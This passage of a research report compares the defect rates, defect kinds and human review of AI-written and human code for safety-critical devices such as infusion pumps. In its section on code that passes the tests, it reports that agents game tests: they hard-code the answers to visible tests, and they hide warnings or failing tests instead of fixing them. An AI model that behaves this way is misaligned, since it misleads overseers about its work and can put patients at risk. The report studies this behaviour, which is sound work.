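The ratio may reflect more than the agents' mistakes. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite earlier work by Duma and others, who found no record of human review for 61.4% of agents' pull requests, so some of the extra fixes may result from lighter checking. Agents also made 69.6% of the fixes to their own merged work. If a project can have an agent make repairs with almost no effort, it may fix small defects that it would have left alone in a person's code. A manufacturer that reviews all code equally might see a smaller gap, or none.

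*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with 2,275 from people, matched by project and period. All came from Python projects with more than 100 stars, and the data run to November 2025. The researchers searched for commits containing words such as "bug" or "fix", then used an automatic tool to trace the repaired lines back to the change that introduced them.

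The study divided each project's use of agents into four equal periods. In all four, a smaller share of agents' pull requests than of people's contained a change that the tool flagged as the cause of a bug. Only the difference in the last period was statistically significant (p = 0.021). Its effect size was 0.068, which for two groups of equal size means a gap of at most about 7 percentage points. One such p-value among four tests is weak evidence that agents do better.

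The tracing tool was also inaccurate. In an earlier evaluation that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues cite, 61% of the changes it flagged had not introduced a bug (a precision of 0.39), and it missed a third of the changes that had introduced one (a recall of 0.67).

Errors this large can hide a real difference. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 agent pull requests introduce a bug, compared with 60 of 1,000 human ones. The tool correctly flags 67 of the 100 agent pull requests and 40 of the 60 human ones. At a precision of 0.39, it also flags about 168 harmless pull requests. If these are split equally between the two groups, the totals become 151 and 124. The measured ratio is then 1.22 instead of the true 1.67, and the difference is no longer statistically significant.

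Equal errors in both groups can shrink a gap but cannot reverse it, so they do not fully explain why agents did better. The choice of tasks might explain it. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that agents worked most often on documentation, dependencies (outside code that a project relies on) and tests. Some documentation changes, such as correcting a spelling mistake in a manual, are very unlikely to introduce a bug, and the study did not match the two groups by task.

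The study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues deserves more weight on whether agents' merged work needed more repair, because they checked that each fix related to the original change. But neither study matched the groups by task, and Takerngsaksiri and colleagues studied older agents than the other study did.

### Why the results conflict

The table sets the main results beside the models that produced them.

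| Study | Models | Measure | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improta and colleagues | gpt-oss-20B (2025), C only | Alerts per function | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Improta and colleagues | gpt-oss-20B (2025), C only | Alerts per KLOC | 47 | 30 |
| Improta and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Alerts on 600 issue-prone tasks | 933 | 947 |
| Mao and colleagues | Mostly ChatGPT, to December 2025 | Alerts per KLOC | 10.04 | 13.56 |
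| Mao and colleagues | Mostly ChatGPT, to December 2025 | High-risk alerts per KLOC | 0.514 | 0.52 |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Five agents, to mid-2025 | Pull requests with a verified fix | 3.68% | 2.34% |
| Mazloomzadeh and colleagues | Five agents, to November 2025 | Pull requests blamed for a bug | Lower in all four periods | Higher in all four periods |

The findings conflict partly because the researchers counted different things. A code-checking tool can flag code that works and miss a wrong formula that breaks none of its rules, so code with fewer alerts can still have more defects. The results also depend on the stage at which the code was examined, since a model's first attempt may contain defects that a developer would correct before keeping the code.

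The choice of tasks can reverse a comparison completely. Suppose that people do 100 hard tasks and 100 easy ones, while agents do 20 hard tasks and 180 easy ones. On hard tasks, people introduce a defect 20% of the time and agents 30%. On easy tasks, people do so 2% of the time and agents 3%:

people: (100 × 0.20 + 100 × 0.02) ÷ 200 = 11%

agents: (20 × 0.30 + 180 × 0.03) ÷ 200 = 5.7%

The agents look about twice as good overall, although they are one and a half times as likely as people to introduce a defect on both easy and hard tasks. A company that looked only at the totals might move its agents to the hard tasks and get more defects than it expected. The totals can also make agents look worse than they are, if people give them the old, tangled code that they avoid themselves.

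Project maintainers filter the code again when they decide what to merge. In the projects that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues studied, maintainers merged 77% of agents' pull requests and about 85% of people's. If defects explain the agents' higher rejection rate, comparing only merged code makes agents look more reliable than they are. The effect may be modest, because Peralta and others (cited by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues) found that only 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests reflected a clear failure by the agent.

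Some of the code counted as human may also be partly AI-written, because developers can paste in a function written by a model without saying so. This makes the two groups look more alike than they are. Mao and colleagues reduced the problem by using older human code, but that code came from a different period of each project than the AI code.

Models keep changing, and newer ones do not always improve on every measure. Improta and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20B 1,000 of the Python tasks that gpt-3.5-turbo had already done. The newer model triggered more ordinary alerts, but fewer of its functions had security alerts. The large gaps for DeepSeek-Coder are weak evidence about the agent that a manufacturer might buy today. Even Opus 4.8, the newest model in the table, predates the latest agents, so a manufacturer should test the version it intends to use.

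### Which measure to use for a safety decision

For a safety decision, the best measure is the number of confirmed defects per completed task, weighted by how much harm each defect could do. A task here means a piece of work with fixed requirements, such as the module that calculates a pump's motor speed. The count should include requirements the author failed to implement and defects in anything extra the author added.

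Counting per task fits the decision because the pump needs one such module, however many lines it takes. If two versions have the same number of defects, the longer one looks better per KLOC. A count per pull request has a similar flaw. If a person does the job in one pull request with a 5% chance of needing a fix, and an agent does it in five with a 2% chance each, the agent has the lower rate per pull request but a nearly 10% chance of needing at least one fix overall. Lines of code are still useful for planning how much time reviewers will need.

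Alerts depend heavily on the tool's rules, so an engineer should confirm each reported defect by describing an input or situation in which the code would do the wrong thing. This takes longer than running a checker, but it removes most of the alerts about style and convention that determined the results of several comparisons above.

A company that counts defects without weighting them by harm could miss a change in risk. In a 2026 study of a Chinese car maker, Zhang and others found no significant change in defect density with AI, but the defects were more severe.

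A company can deal with the choice of tasks by writing the requirements first and then randomly assigning each task to a person or the agent. With enough tasks, both will get roughly equal numbers of hard ones. None of the studies in the table assigned real project work this way, and random assignment is the main advantage a company's own trial can have over them.

Such a trial should not rely on follow-up fixes alone, because they are too rare. A company would need about 2,500 tasks each from people and the agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as 3.68% against 2.34%. Searching the code thoroughly before release reveals more defects, so fewer tasks are enough. If the search finds an average of 0.2 confirmed defects per task for people and 0.32 for the agent, which is a similar ratio, about 280 tasks each would be enough. This assumes defects arise independently,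 and the trial would need more tasks if they cluster. Even 280 tasks is a lot for a maker of infusion pumps, so a small company may be able to rule out only large differences.

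## How the errors in AI-written code differ in kind

When two modules have the same number of defects, one can still be much more dangerous than the other. For example, if the code that calculates an infusion pump's motor speed calls a function that doesn't exist, the build fails and the author corrects the mistake within minutes. If a duration of zero makes the code divide by zero, a well-designed pump stops and sounds an alarm. But if the code rounds the duration down to whole hours, an infusion that a nurse sets for 90 minutes runs 50% too fast, while the screen shows the pump working normally.

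Each of these mistakes counts as one defect, but the harm it does depends largely on how soon somebody notices it. A wrong but plausible value may go unnoticed for years. Anyone comparing AI and human code therefore needs to know what kinds of mistake each contains, as well as how many.

### Two ways of sorting errors

Orthogonal Defect Classification (ODC), which IBM researchers developed around 1990, sorts defects by the change needed to fix them. Improta and colleagues used six of its eight defect types, leaving out documentation and build problems. The pump examples here are invented.

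| ODC type | What the correction changes | Example in a pump |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | How the code sets a value | The running total isn't reset for a new patient |
| Algorithm | The calculation or the flow of control | The code rounds the duration down to whole hours |
| Interface | How a function exchanges data with other code | A call passes volume and duration in the wrong order |
| Checking | Validation or error handling | The code accepts any rate, however high |
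| Timing/Serialization | The order of events, or access to shared data | The rate changes halfway through a calculation that uses it |
| Function/Class/Object | The structure of a function or data type | One variable holds the rate for both of the pump's channels |

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a numbered list of hundreds of software weaknesses, maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. CWE-120 is a buffer overflow, in which a program copies data into an area of memory without checking that it fits. CWE-78 is command injection, in which text from outside the program becomes part of a command to the operating system. The list is used mainly for security, but a buffer overflow can also corrupt a patient's stored dose without an attacker.

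Neither system ranks defects by the harm they could do. The Algorithm type, for example, includes both wrong formulas and correct functions with too many branches. The same defect can also fall under different types in different languages. When Improta and colleagues assigned 834 rules from three checking tools to ODC types, an input that a function never uses counted as an Assignment defect in Python but a Function/Class/Object defect in C. It is therefore safer to compare human and AI authors within one language.

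### Defect types in human and AI code

Human code had more of the problems that build up in large, old projects. In Java, about 48% of the alerts on human code were of the Algorithm type, and the most common alert was for excessive branching. In Python, 56% were of the Interface type, mostly because of the rule about private members of objects.

The older AI models made simpler mistakes and repeated them. Unused inputs accounted for 7.8% of the alerts on human C code, 11.8% for gpt-oss-20B, 22.1% for Qwen2.5-Coder and 31.5% for DeepSeek-Coder. The alert is the same whether the unused input is a harmless leftover or a patient's weight that the function should have used to calculate a dose. DeepSeek-Coder also left debugging messages in its Java code about 38,000 times, and in about 17,000 places its C code did not check whether a function had succeeded.

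The difference in kind between AI and human coding errors seems to be fading. On the 600 issue-prone tasks that Improta and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8, the mix of defect types in the model's code closely resembled the mix in human code.

### Security weaknesses, and a conflict over C

In Python and Java, the older models' code had more security weaknesses than human code. Command injection appeared 13,419 times in gpt-3.5-turbo's Python functions and 2,243 times in the human versions. DeepSeek-Coder's Java functions wrote sensitive information to log files about eight times as often as the human versions did.

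In C, the order reversed for the most serious findings. The table covers the same 280,518 functions for each author, and the rates per KLOC are again approximate.

| Author of C code | High-severity findings | High-severity per KLOC | Buffer overflows (CWE-120) | Race conditions (CWE-362) | Command injection (CWE-78) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 13,565 | 1.8 | 29,164 | 3,089 | 598 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 5,941 | 1.5 | 22,454 | 5,231 | 1,088 |
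| Qwen2.5-Coder | 6,580 | 1.9 | 14,231 | 3,739 | 615 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 11,491 | 5.8 | 16,786 | 6,593 | 1,450 |

Human-written code had the most defects per function, but not per line. Human functions were about two to four times as long as the models', and a function that leaves out half the work also leaves out some of the memory copying that causes overflows. About 16% of Qwen2.5-Coder's C functions were empty or too malformed for the tools to read, which lowers its defect count.

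Mao and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern in code that developers had kept. High-risk alerts were denser in AI code than in human code in C, but denser in human code in Python and Java. Mao and colleagues counted alerts per line, and this difference in units explains part of the conflict over C. It can't explain the conflict over Python and Java, where counting per line would make the older models look even worse. That conflict may arise because developers select and edit AI code, and the two studies also used different security tools. For Opus 4.8, the gap in C had almost closed, with high-severity findings in 14.0% of its functions and 15.0% of the human ones. For a brake supplier that writes in C, these results don't establish whether AI or human code is safer.

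The older models' extra weaknesses in C might matter less in a small motor controller than in a networked hospital computer. Command injection requires an operating system that accepts text commands, and the race conditions in the table typically involve a file that changes between a check and its use. A small motor controller may have neither text commands nor files, though it can still have a buffer overflow.

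*Human vs AI* (Lee, Ju and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study of newer models, compared C programs by GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with the accepted human answers to 113 programming questions on Stack Overflow. It counted calls to standard C functions that are dangerous when misused, such as `strcpy`, which copies text without checking its length. The AI programs contained 1.9 to 2.7 of these calls per file, compared with 0.5 in the human answers. But tools flagged 54% of the human calls as unsafe, compared with 34% for GPT-5, 42% for Claude and 44% for Gemini.

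Multiplying the number of risky function calls per line by the share flagged as unsafe gives about 10 unsafe calls per thousand lines of code for people and 10 to 12 for the models. The models used risky functions more often but handled each one more carefully, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The human figure is based on only 31 flagged calls.

Lee and colleagues also asked GPT to correct its code, naming the risky function each time. The number of files with an unsafe `strcpy` fell from 9 to 2, but for `read`, which has no obviously safer substitute, it fell only from 13 to 12.

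### Invented functions and packages

*A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025, updated to June 2026) reviewed 126 studies. Of these, 83% reported functional bugs, such as wrong output, 59% reported problems with reliability, performance or maintainability, and 48% reported syntax errors. These are shares of studies, so they don't show how common each bug is. The review concludes that most of the bug types also occur in human code. It singles out hallucination, in which a model invents something that doesn't exist, such as a function or library, as the exception.

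An invented function is usually cheap in C. Suppose that an agent writes this line for the pump:

`rate = Pump_GetVerifiedRate(channel);`

If the agent calls `Pump_GetVerifiedRate` and no library contains it, the program won't build. The mistake is dangerous when the function is real but the agent misunderstands what it does, as people also do. If `Pump_GetRate` returns tenths of a millilitre and the agent treats them as whole millilitres, the program builds and runs, but the rate is wrong by a factor of ten.

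Models sometimes invent packages, the bundles of ready-made code that programmers download from a public registry. This carries a different risk, because an attacker can register a name that models tend to invent. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, tested five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 on nearly 200,000 requests for Python or JavaScript code. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages mentioned did not exist. In 2024, the average was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. Open models seem to have improved a great deal, since the only one in the new test, DeepSeek V3.2, had a rate of 4.8%. Commercial models have hardly changed, since the best rate among them in 2024 was already 3.6%.

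About 1% of the invented names became the names of real packages within six months, and at least 23 had previously belonged to malicious packages. Churilov tested models that answered in one attempt, so an agent that looks up a package before using it might do better. People rarely invent package names, but they do mistype them, and attackers exploited such typos long before AI wrote code. A company that builds from a fixed set of approved libraries is largely protected from both kinds of error, because a wrong name makes the build fail.

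### Code that passes the tests but not the requirement

An agent whose only feedback comes from tests can satisfy them without solving the problem. This function passes two tests of a pump's rate calculation:

```c
int rate_ml_per_hour(int volume_ml, int minutes) {
    if (volume_ml == 60 && minutes == 30) return 120;
    if (volume_ml == 50 && minutes == 60) return 50;
    return 100;
}
```

For every other setting, the pump runs at 100 ml an hour. The value is believable, nothing crashes, and the test report is perfect.

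*SpecBench* (2026) measured this behaviour by giving agents a specification and a set of visible tests, then running hidden tests on their code. The gap between the two pass rates grew as the tasks became more complex. Some agents had stored the visible tests' answers in a lookup table, like the function above. Others had written features that worked separately but not together. In a pump, for example, the rate control and the countdown might each pass their tests even though changing the rate doesn't update the time remaining.

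*EvilGenie* (2025) found that agents gamed tests far more often when the problem was ambiguous, which supports writing precise requirements. Anthropic's newer reasoning models did this less than its older ones, but the researchers could not rule out that the behaviour had merely moved to harder tasks. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) describes a related behaviour, in which an assistant hides a warning or failing test instead of fixing its cause.

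People do this too, sometimes deliberately. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and turned on full emissions controls only during them.

### Errors that hide a failure

Some code detects that something has gone wrong and carries on as if it hadn't. This invented function reads the pressure in a pump's tubing:

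```c
int read_pressure(void) {
    int p;
    if (sensor_read(&p) != OK)
        return 0;
    return p;
}
```

If the sensor fails, the function reports a pressure of zero. The pump detects a blocked tube by checking for high pressure, so the blockage alarm will never sound while the sensor is broken. A crash would have been safer, because the nurse would have known about it.

*AIRA* (Parris, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a program fails to save a record but still returns "ok". Parris built a scanner for patterns like this and ran it on 955 files attributed to AI and 955 human ones. It reported 1.8 times as many high-severity findings in the AI files (0.435 per file, against 0.242 in the human files). The AI files had the higher rate in JavaScript, Python and TypeScript, though pump and brake controllers are not usually written in any of these languages.

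Parris suggests that training may cause the habit, because people who rate a model's code may penalize a crash more than a wrong result. That is plausible, but comparing finished files can't test it. The scanner also checks for several other problems, and some of the code it flags may be correct. For example, code that keeps a pump delivering a heart drug after its display fails may be correct, provided that it also sounds an alarm.

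Mao and colleagues provide some independent support. Errors that the program detects but does nothing about (CWE-390) made up a larger share of the alerts on AI code than of those on human code. The same was true of errors that the program never catches (CWE-248), but these usually cause a visible crash, so AI code doesn't always hide its failures.

Human programmers neglect failures too. In the Python functions that Improta and colleagues studied, about half of all security findings on human code were poor checks for unusual conditions (CWE-754). The tool reported 13,157 of these in human code and 1,539 in code from gpt-3.5-turbo, though it gave them its lowest severity rating. None of these studies shows whether the newest models hide failures less often.

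### Missing checks that nobody asked for

An experienced pump engineer asked for "a function that sets the infusion rate" would probably add a maximum, or ask what it should be, even though the request doesn't include one. A model may write a function that accepts 9,999 ml an hour, which would still pass every test of normal rates.

*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) collected 170 confirmed security failures in agents' code that had passed its tests. The researchers sorted them into missing protections, protections that were too weak, and new weaknesses that the agent had added. In four cases, the agent kept an unsafe setting from the code it was given. In another nine, the code's security depended on conditions of use that the task didn't specify.

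Opus 4.8 still had this problem in Python. Its excess of high-severity findings came mainly from command injection and CWE-611, in which a program reads a document without blocking instructions in it to open other files. In both cases the code works on ordinary input but lacks a precaution against unusual input.

But models can also add too many checks, as they did for missing data in the automotive comparison by Zinovyeva and colleagues. Models may add checks that are standard for a kind of function but miss those that depend on knowledge of the device or its surroundings, such as a maximum infusion rate, which would explain both findings. People omit checks too, and missing length checks cause the buffer overflows that are so common in human C code.

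### Plausible but wrong domain rules

AI-written code can also contain mistakes about the world even when the programming is sound. Gao and colleagues describe an AI-written program for a lease contract that was priced in US dollars, but the program treated every amount as Ether, a cryptocurrency. They also cite robot programs that commanded physically impractical movements.

Zinovyeva and colleagues give the example of an automotive requirement that a function check whether engine speed stays between 800 and 6,000 revolutions per minute. The requirement is rated ASIL D, the highest integrity level for cars. They gave the models such requirements. Without them, a model would have to guess the limits, and a reader who didn't know the engine would find 600 and 7,000 just as reasonable.

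Their C++ results suggest that general models lack this kind of local knowledge. The engineers did best on the C++ rules, which included many of the company's own conventions. Claude Sonnet 4 broke about three times as many per function, even with the rules in its instructions. A smaller model, Qwen3 32B, improved from 1.73 breaches per function to 1.25 after training on a selection of the company's code. These breaches of coding patterns are less serious than a wrong engine limit.

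None of these studies gives a rate for code that applies the wrong domain rules, such as an incorrect limit for a particular engine or drug, because general checking tools don't contain the correct limits. Newly hired engineers also make this mistake. It is among the most dangerous errors on this list because the program runs normally and a test written from the same wrong assumption will pass.

### Weighting a comparison by severity

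A company can account for these differences by weighting each confirmed defect by its expected harm. Ratings from a security tool are a poor substitute because they mainly reflect how easily an attacker could exploit a weakness.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people and an agent write the same set of pump modules, and that reviewers confirm these defects:

| Effect of the defect | Weight | People | Agent |
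|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong text on a service screen | 1 | 14 | 6 |
| Pump stops and sounds an alarm | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Wrong dose with no alarm | 100 | 1 | 3 |
| Total defects | | 20 | 12 |

people: (14 × 1) + (5 × 10) + (1 × 100) = 164

agent: (6 × 1) + (3 × 10) + (3 × 100) = 336

The agent's code has 40% fewer defects but about twice the expected harm.

The weights are judgements, so the company should set them before it sees the results and then check how much the comparison depends on them. If the other weights stay the same, the two totals are equal when a silent wrong dose has a weight of 14. The agent's code is worse if a silent wrong dose is more than 1.4 times as bad as a pump that stops with an alarm, and few hospitals would accept a lower ratio.

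The same calculation works on real results. On the 200 issue-prone Python tasks, Opus 4.8's code had 239 ordinary alerts and the human code 284, but 15 of the model's functions had a high-severity security finding, compared with 3 of the human ones. If each such function counts as *w* ordinary alerts, the totals are equal when:

239 + 15*w* = 284 + 3*w*, so *w* = 3.75

In one of the three languages, the human code is better if a high-severity finding is considered at least four times as bad as an ordinary alert. In C and Java, the weighting doesn't change which code is better. The model's C code did slightly better than the human code on both ordinary alerts and high-severity findings. Its Java code had more ordinary alerts than the human code and the same number of functions with high-severity findings.

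Weighted totals are less certain than plain counts because they depend mostly on the rarest defects. In the pump example, four defects could cause a silent wrong dose. If each had been equally likely to appear in either set of code, the agent's code would still have contained three or more of them 31% of the time. The company could compare more modules, or search for the dangerous kind by running every module with failed sensors, extreme settings and durations that no existing test uses.

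## Whether human reviewers catch the errors in AI-written code

Careful review may be the best chance of stopping a defect that silently changes a dose. But reviewers use what they know about a code's author to decide where to look and how closely.

### What review assumes about the author

A reviewer who can't see why a pump's code rounds a duration down can ask the colleague who wrote it, and a hesitant answer is a warning. If an AI agent wrote the code, its explanation may be wrong, and the engineer who instructed it may never have thought about rounding. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) analysed a sample of articles and Reddit threads by software practitioners. The practitioners often complained that reviewers had to work out the purpose of AI-written code themselves before they could judge it.

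Reviewers also learn their colleagues' habits. If one engineer tends to forget to handle sensor failures, the reviewer checks for that first. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, who said that when an AI had written the change, they relied less on the author's track record and paid more attention to the size of the change and the expertise of the person who prompted the AI. Models have habits too, but a reviewer may have to relearn them after each update.

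Untidy code often comes from an author who was rushed or confused, so reviewers can treat it as a sign to read more carefully. A model can write neat code around a wrong formula, which leaves reviewers without that sign. Some practitioners in Agarwal and colleagues' sample said that polished code made reviewers less careful. Their opinion is plausible, but the study did not count missed defects.

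AI-written code most clearly breaks the assumption that nobody writes code faster than others can read it. Inspectors in Buck's IBM study found fewer defects when they read faster than 125 lines an hour. At that speed, a reviewer needs less than an hour to read a day's work from a programmer who writes 100 lines a day, but 16 hours to read a day's work from an agent that submits 2,000.

### How much review AI-written changes receive

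Agarwal and colleagues also examined pull requests from 2,860 GitHub projects that contained both agents' and people's work. The agents' pull requests date mainly from May 2025 to February 2026. Of these, 50.2% received no review comments, compared with 37.9% of people's. The average project merged similar shares with no human review, 34.5% of agents' pull requests and 30.5% of people's. The two groups differed more in who reviewed their pull requests.

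| People who took part in the review | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the developer who invoked the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Somebody other than the author or invoking developer took part in reviewing 48% of people's pull requests but only 25% of agents'.

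These averages cover a period of rapid change. In mid-2025, projects merged more than half of agents' pull requests without human review. By February 2026 that share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the rate for people's pull requests, which stayed near 14%. The median time to merge an agent's pull request rose from about 20 minutes to two or three hours, while people's still took about eight hours. Projects also seem to choose what to review by risk. In projects that merged some changes unreviewed, 69% of agents' test changes skipped review, compared with 25% of their bug fixes.

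Other evidence suggests that reviewers are paying less attention. Yu and others, cited by Agarwal and colleagues, found that individual reviewers approved more of agents' work and commented less over time. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found that human review comments per line fell in leading open-source AI projects as the amount of code grew. The rate was far lower still for automated accounts. These findings are compatible with wider review coverage, because a team can look at more of its changes while giving each one less thought.

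### Why the figures for review differ

Published figures for unreviewed agent code range from about a tenth to well over half, partly because researchers define "reviewed" differently. The 61.4% reported by Duma and others is the share of pull requests with no recorded human review. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) treated any human comment as evidence of review, which would include a request to rerun the tests. By that rule, 1,249 of 11,048 closed agent pull requests (11%) were unreviewed.

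Even a pull request that passes this rule may have had little scrutiny. Peralta and colleagues read 364 merged pull requests and found that in 79.1%, no reviewer had prompted a revision or changed the code directly. Reviewers had done one or the other in 15.4%, ranging from 29 of 49 pull requests by GitHub Copilot to 1 of 167 by OpenAI Codex, and the rest were unclear. The record doesn't show whether a change merged untouched because it was correct or because nobody read it properly.

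The share of pull requests that go unreviewed also depends on whether it is calculated across all pull requests or averaged across projects. Suppose one project merges 900 agent pull requests and reviews them all, while another merges 100 and reviews none. Only 10% of the pull requests went unreviewed, but the average of the two projects' rates is 50%. This is one reason Agarwal and colleagues report both 34.5% and 12%. The other is that the 34.5% figure covers the whole period, including the early months when review was rare.

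The most important question for a safety engineer is how to count the developer who invoked the agent. If the agent is the author, that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and about 65% of agents' pull requests received independent review, compared with 48% of people's. If the agent is a tool, the developer is checking their own work, and the figure for agents drops to 25%. Agarwal and colleagues consider both readings defensible.

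For software that controls a pump or a brake, it is safer not to count the engineer who instructed the agent as an independent reviewer. An engineer who gives an agent the wrong maximum dose will probably check the code against the same wrong number. A company that must show independent verification, as DO-178C requires for many objectives at Level A, should therefore have a second person check the code.

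### Experiments on people reviewing AI code

Review records can't show which defects reviewers missed. Measuring that requires an experiment in which the researchers know where the defects are, and several studies have come close to meeting this condition.

In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 Microsoft engineers each review four pieces of code in late 2025. Three of the pieces contained two to four planted bugs. Each description included a randomly assigned sentence saying that AI had or had not helped write the code. The AI label had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or its author, or on the number of comments. The estimated effect on ratings of the author's competence was −0.03 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.13 to 0.06), so a large effect is unlikely. Some engineers may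 not have noticed the label, which would hide a real effect.

The outcomes in this experiment did not include the share of planted bugs that engineers found. Some engineers left no comments even on code with planted bugs, and the researchers then required later participants to leave at least one. Engineers rated identical code about 0.15 standard deviations higher when it appeared to come from a principal engineer instead of a junior one. An agent's code might gain the same advantage when a senior engineer submits it.

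Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but some passages carried a label attributing them to a fictional AI tool. Participants looked at the same passage for longer when it had the label, by about 5 seconds on a six-line passage that normally took 15 seconds, and by about 15 seconds, or 60%, on a more complex passage of 25 lines.

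Participants did not use the extra time to read more closely, although many said they had been more thorough. Short eye movements suggest line-by-line study and long ones suggest skimming, and the label did not change their length. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers chose not to score how many of them participants found. They cite earlier work by Chandrika and others that linked longer looks at faulty code with finding more bugs, so the extra time may still have helped.

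The interviews showed that 12 of the 32 participants changed what they looked for when they saw the label. Those who trusted AI expected its logic to be sound and concentrated on style and consistency, while those who distrusted it concentrated on the logic. Two reviewers of the same pump module could therefore have quite different chances of noticing that it rounds the duration down.

The experiment in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano et al., 2026) came closer to measuring detection. Each of its 385 participants accepted or rejected a proposed revision, which was correct for some participants and incorrect for others. Labelling the revision as human or AI work had no statistically supported effect on their decisions, but they accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex.

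Two smaller experiments did find that students reviewed code differently when they thought a machine had written it. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024), 28 students checked and repaired code written by GitHub Copilot. Those who knew its source checked more and performed better on some measures. In a 2020 study by Huang and others, as summarised by Rahman and colleagues, 37 students accepted pull requests slightly less often when the label named a machine as the author. That label referred to an older kind of automatic repair tool.

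None of these experiments compares the share of defects reviewers find in AI-written code with the share they find in human-written code, and none set out to test safety-critical code. The pump engineer therefore can't take a detection yield from them for the calculation. If the engineer assumes that reviewers will find about half the defects in an agent's code, as they do when inspecting human-written code, the company has to check that assumption itself.

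### Do reviewers trust AI code too much?

Experiments give little support to the idea that reviewers check code less carefully when they know an AI wrote it. People who supervise a reliable machine may stop checking it properly, which researchers call over-reliance on automation, so an AI label might lead reviewers to approve more bad code or spend less time on it. The label made no clear difference in the two largest experiments, and in the smaller ones it led people to look longer, check more or accept less.

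Practitioners' self-reports are consistent with this. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 64.9% said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human ones. If some uncertainty remained at the end of a review, 43.9% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human one. But participants in the eye-tracking experiment overestimated how closely they were reading AI code.

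Over-reliance could still arise in ways that these experiments don't test. Most of them change only the label on the code, so they don't show how people respond to code that is unusually neat or arrives in unusual quantities. They also last about an hour, and a reviewer who has approved 200 correct changes from an agent may read the next one differently. The decline in commenting that Yu and others found is consistent with either growing trust or an improving agent, since better code needs fewer comments.

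Suspicion may fade as people use AI themselves. Gai and others, cited by Butler and colleagues, found that at a large Chinese technology company, only reviewers who had not adopted AI rated engineers who used it as less competent. Nearly all of the Microsoft engineers used AI.

The risk may be greatest when the only reviewer is the developer who invoked the agent. In an experiment by Perry and others, 47 people worked on security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, and were more confident that it was secure. The participants were writing code rather than reviewing it, but a developer who alone checks an agent's work is in much the same position.

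Reviewers may also rely on automated comments. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed programs, either starting with an automated review or working without one. According to *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), such reviews drew people's attention to particular places and increased the number of minor issues they found, but not the number of serious ones.

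The evidence doesn't show that reviewers approve code because an AI wrote it. It is still unclear whether months of reviewing mostly correct AI code make them careless, but a company can test this on its own reviewers.

### Changes to review practice

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) points out that researchers have not yet established which kinds of evidence improve the review of AI-written changes. Most of the available remedies are based on studies of human-written code or on indirect results.

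The most common suggestion is to make changes smaller. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that, within the same project, agents' pull requests with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a verified fix. This is not a strong argument for splitting up large changes, because the odds rose less than the number of commits. If a pull request with one commit has a 1% chance of needing a fix, one with ten commits has a chance of about 5.8%, while ten pull requests with one commit each would need 0.1 fixes on average. Larger changes may also need more fixes because the work is harder. In the experiment by Singh and colleagues, people accepted more wrong revisions when the code was complex, which is a better argument for smaller changes. A change that does one thing should be easier to judge, provided that somebody also reviews how the pieces work together.

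A limit on reading speed has better support, though only from studies of human-written code. The company can use it to limit how much code the agent submits. If four reviewers each read for two hours a day at 125 lines an hour, they can cover 5,000 lines in a five-day week, or 2,500 if two people must read every line. Any code beyond that should wait. Recording the hours spent will show which reviews were too fast, but not whether the slow ones were careful, because participants in the eye-tracking experiment spent longer without reading more closely.

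Step-by-step procedures may help reviewers more than a checklist of typical AI errors, since they worked better than a checklist in the experiment by Porter and colleagues. Instead of telling reviewers to "check error handling", a pump company could tell one to find every sensor reading and trace what the program does if the sensor fails, and another to compare every limit in the code with the requirements. None of the experiments on AI code tested such procedures, but assigning them would at least keep reviewers from choosing what to check based on how much they trust AI.

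Reviewers also need the prompt that the agent received. Fourteen of the 32 participants in the experiment by Khojah and colleagues used the prompt shown beside the labelled code. Some checked the code against it as if it were a requirement, and others read it as an explanation of what the code did. Checking code against the prompt is risky if the prompt is wrong, so reviewers should also have the approved requirement.

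Each AI-written change should have a named engineer who can explain it without asking the agent. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 29.3% of respondents gave unclear ownership as a reason to pause the review of an AI-written change, twice the 14.6% for human changes. This shows that reviewers want an owner, but it doesn't show that having one helps them find defects. The explanation is most useful when the reviewer asks about particular cases, such as what happens if a nurse enters 90 minutes. If the engineer can't answer, nobody understands that part of the code. The named engineer should not be the only reviewer, and the review tool could hide their rank because rank affects ratings.

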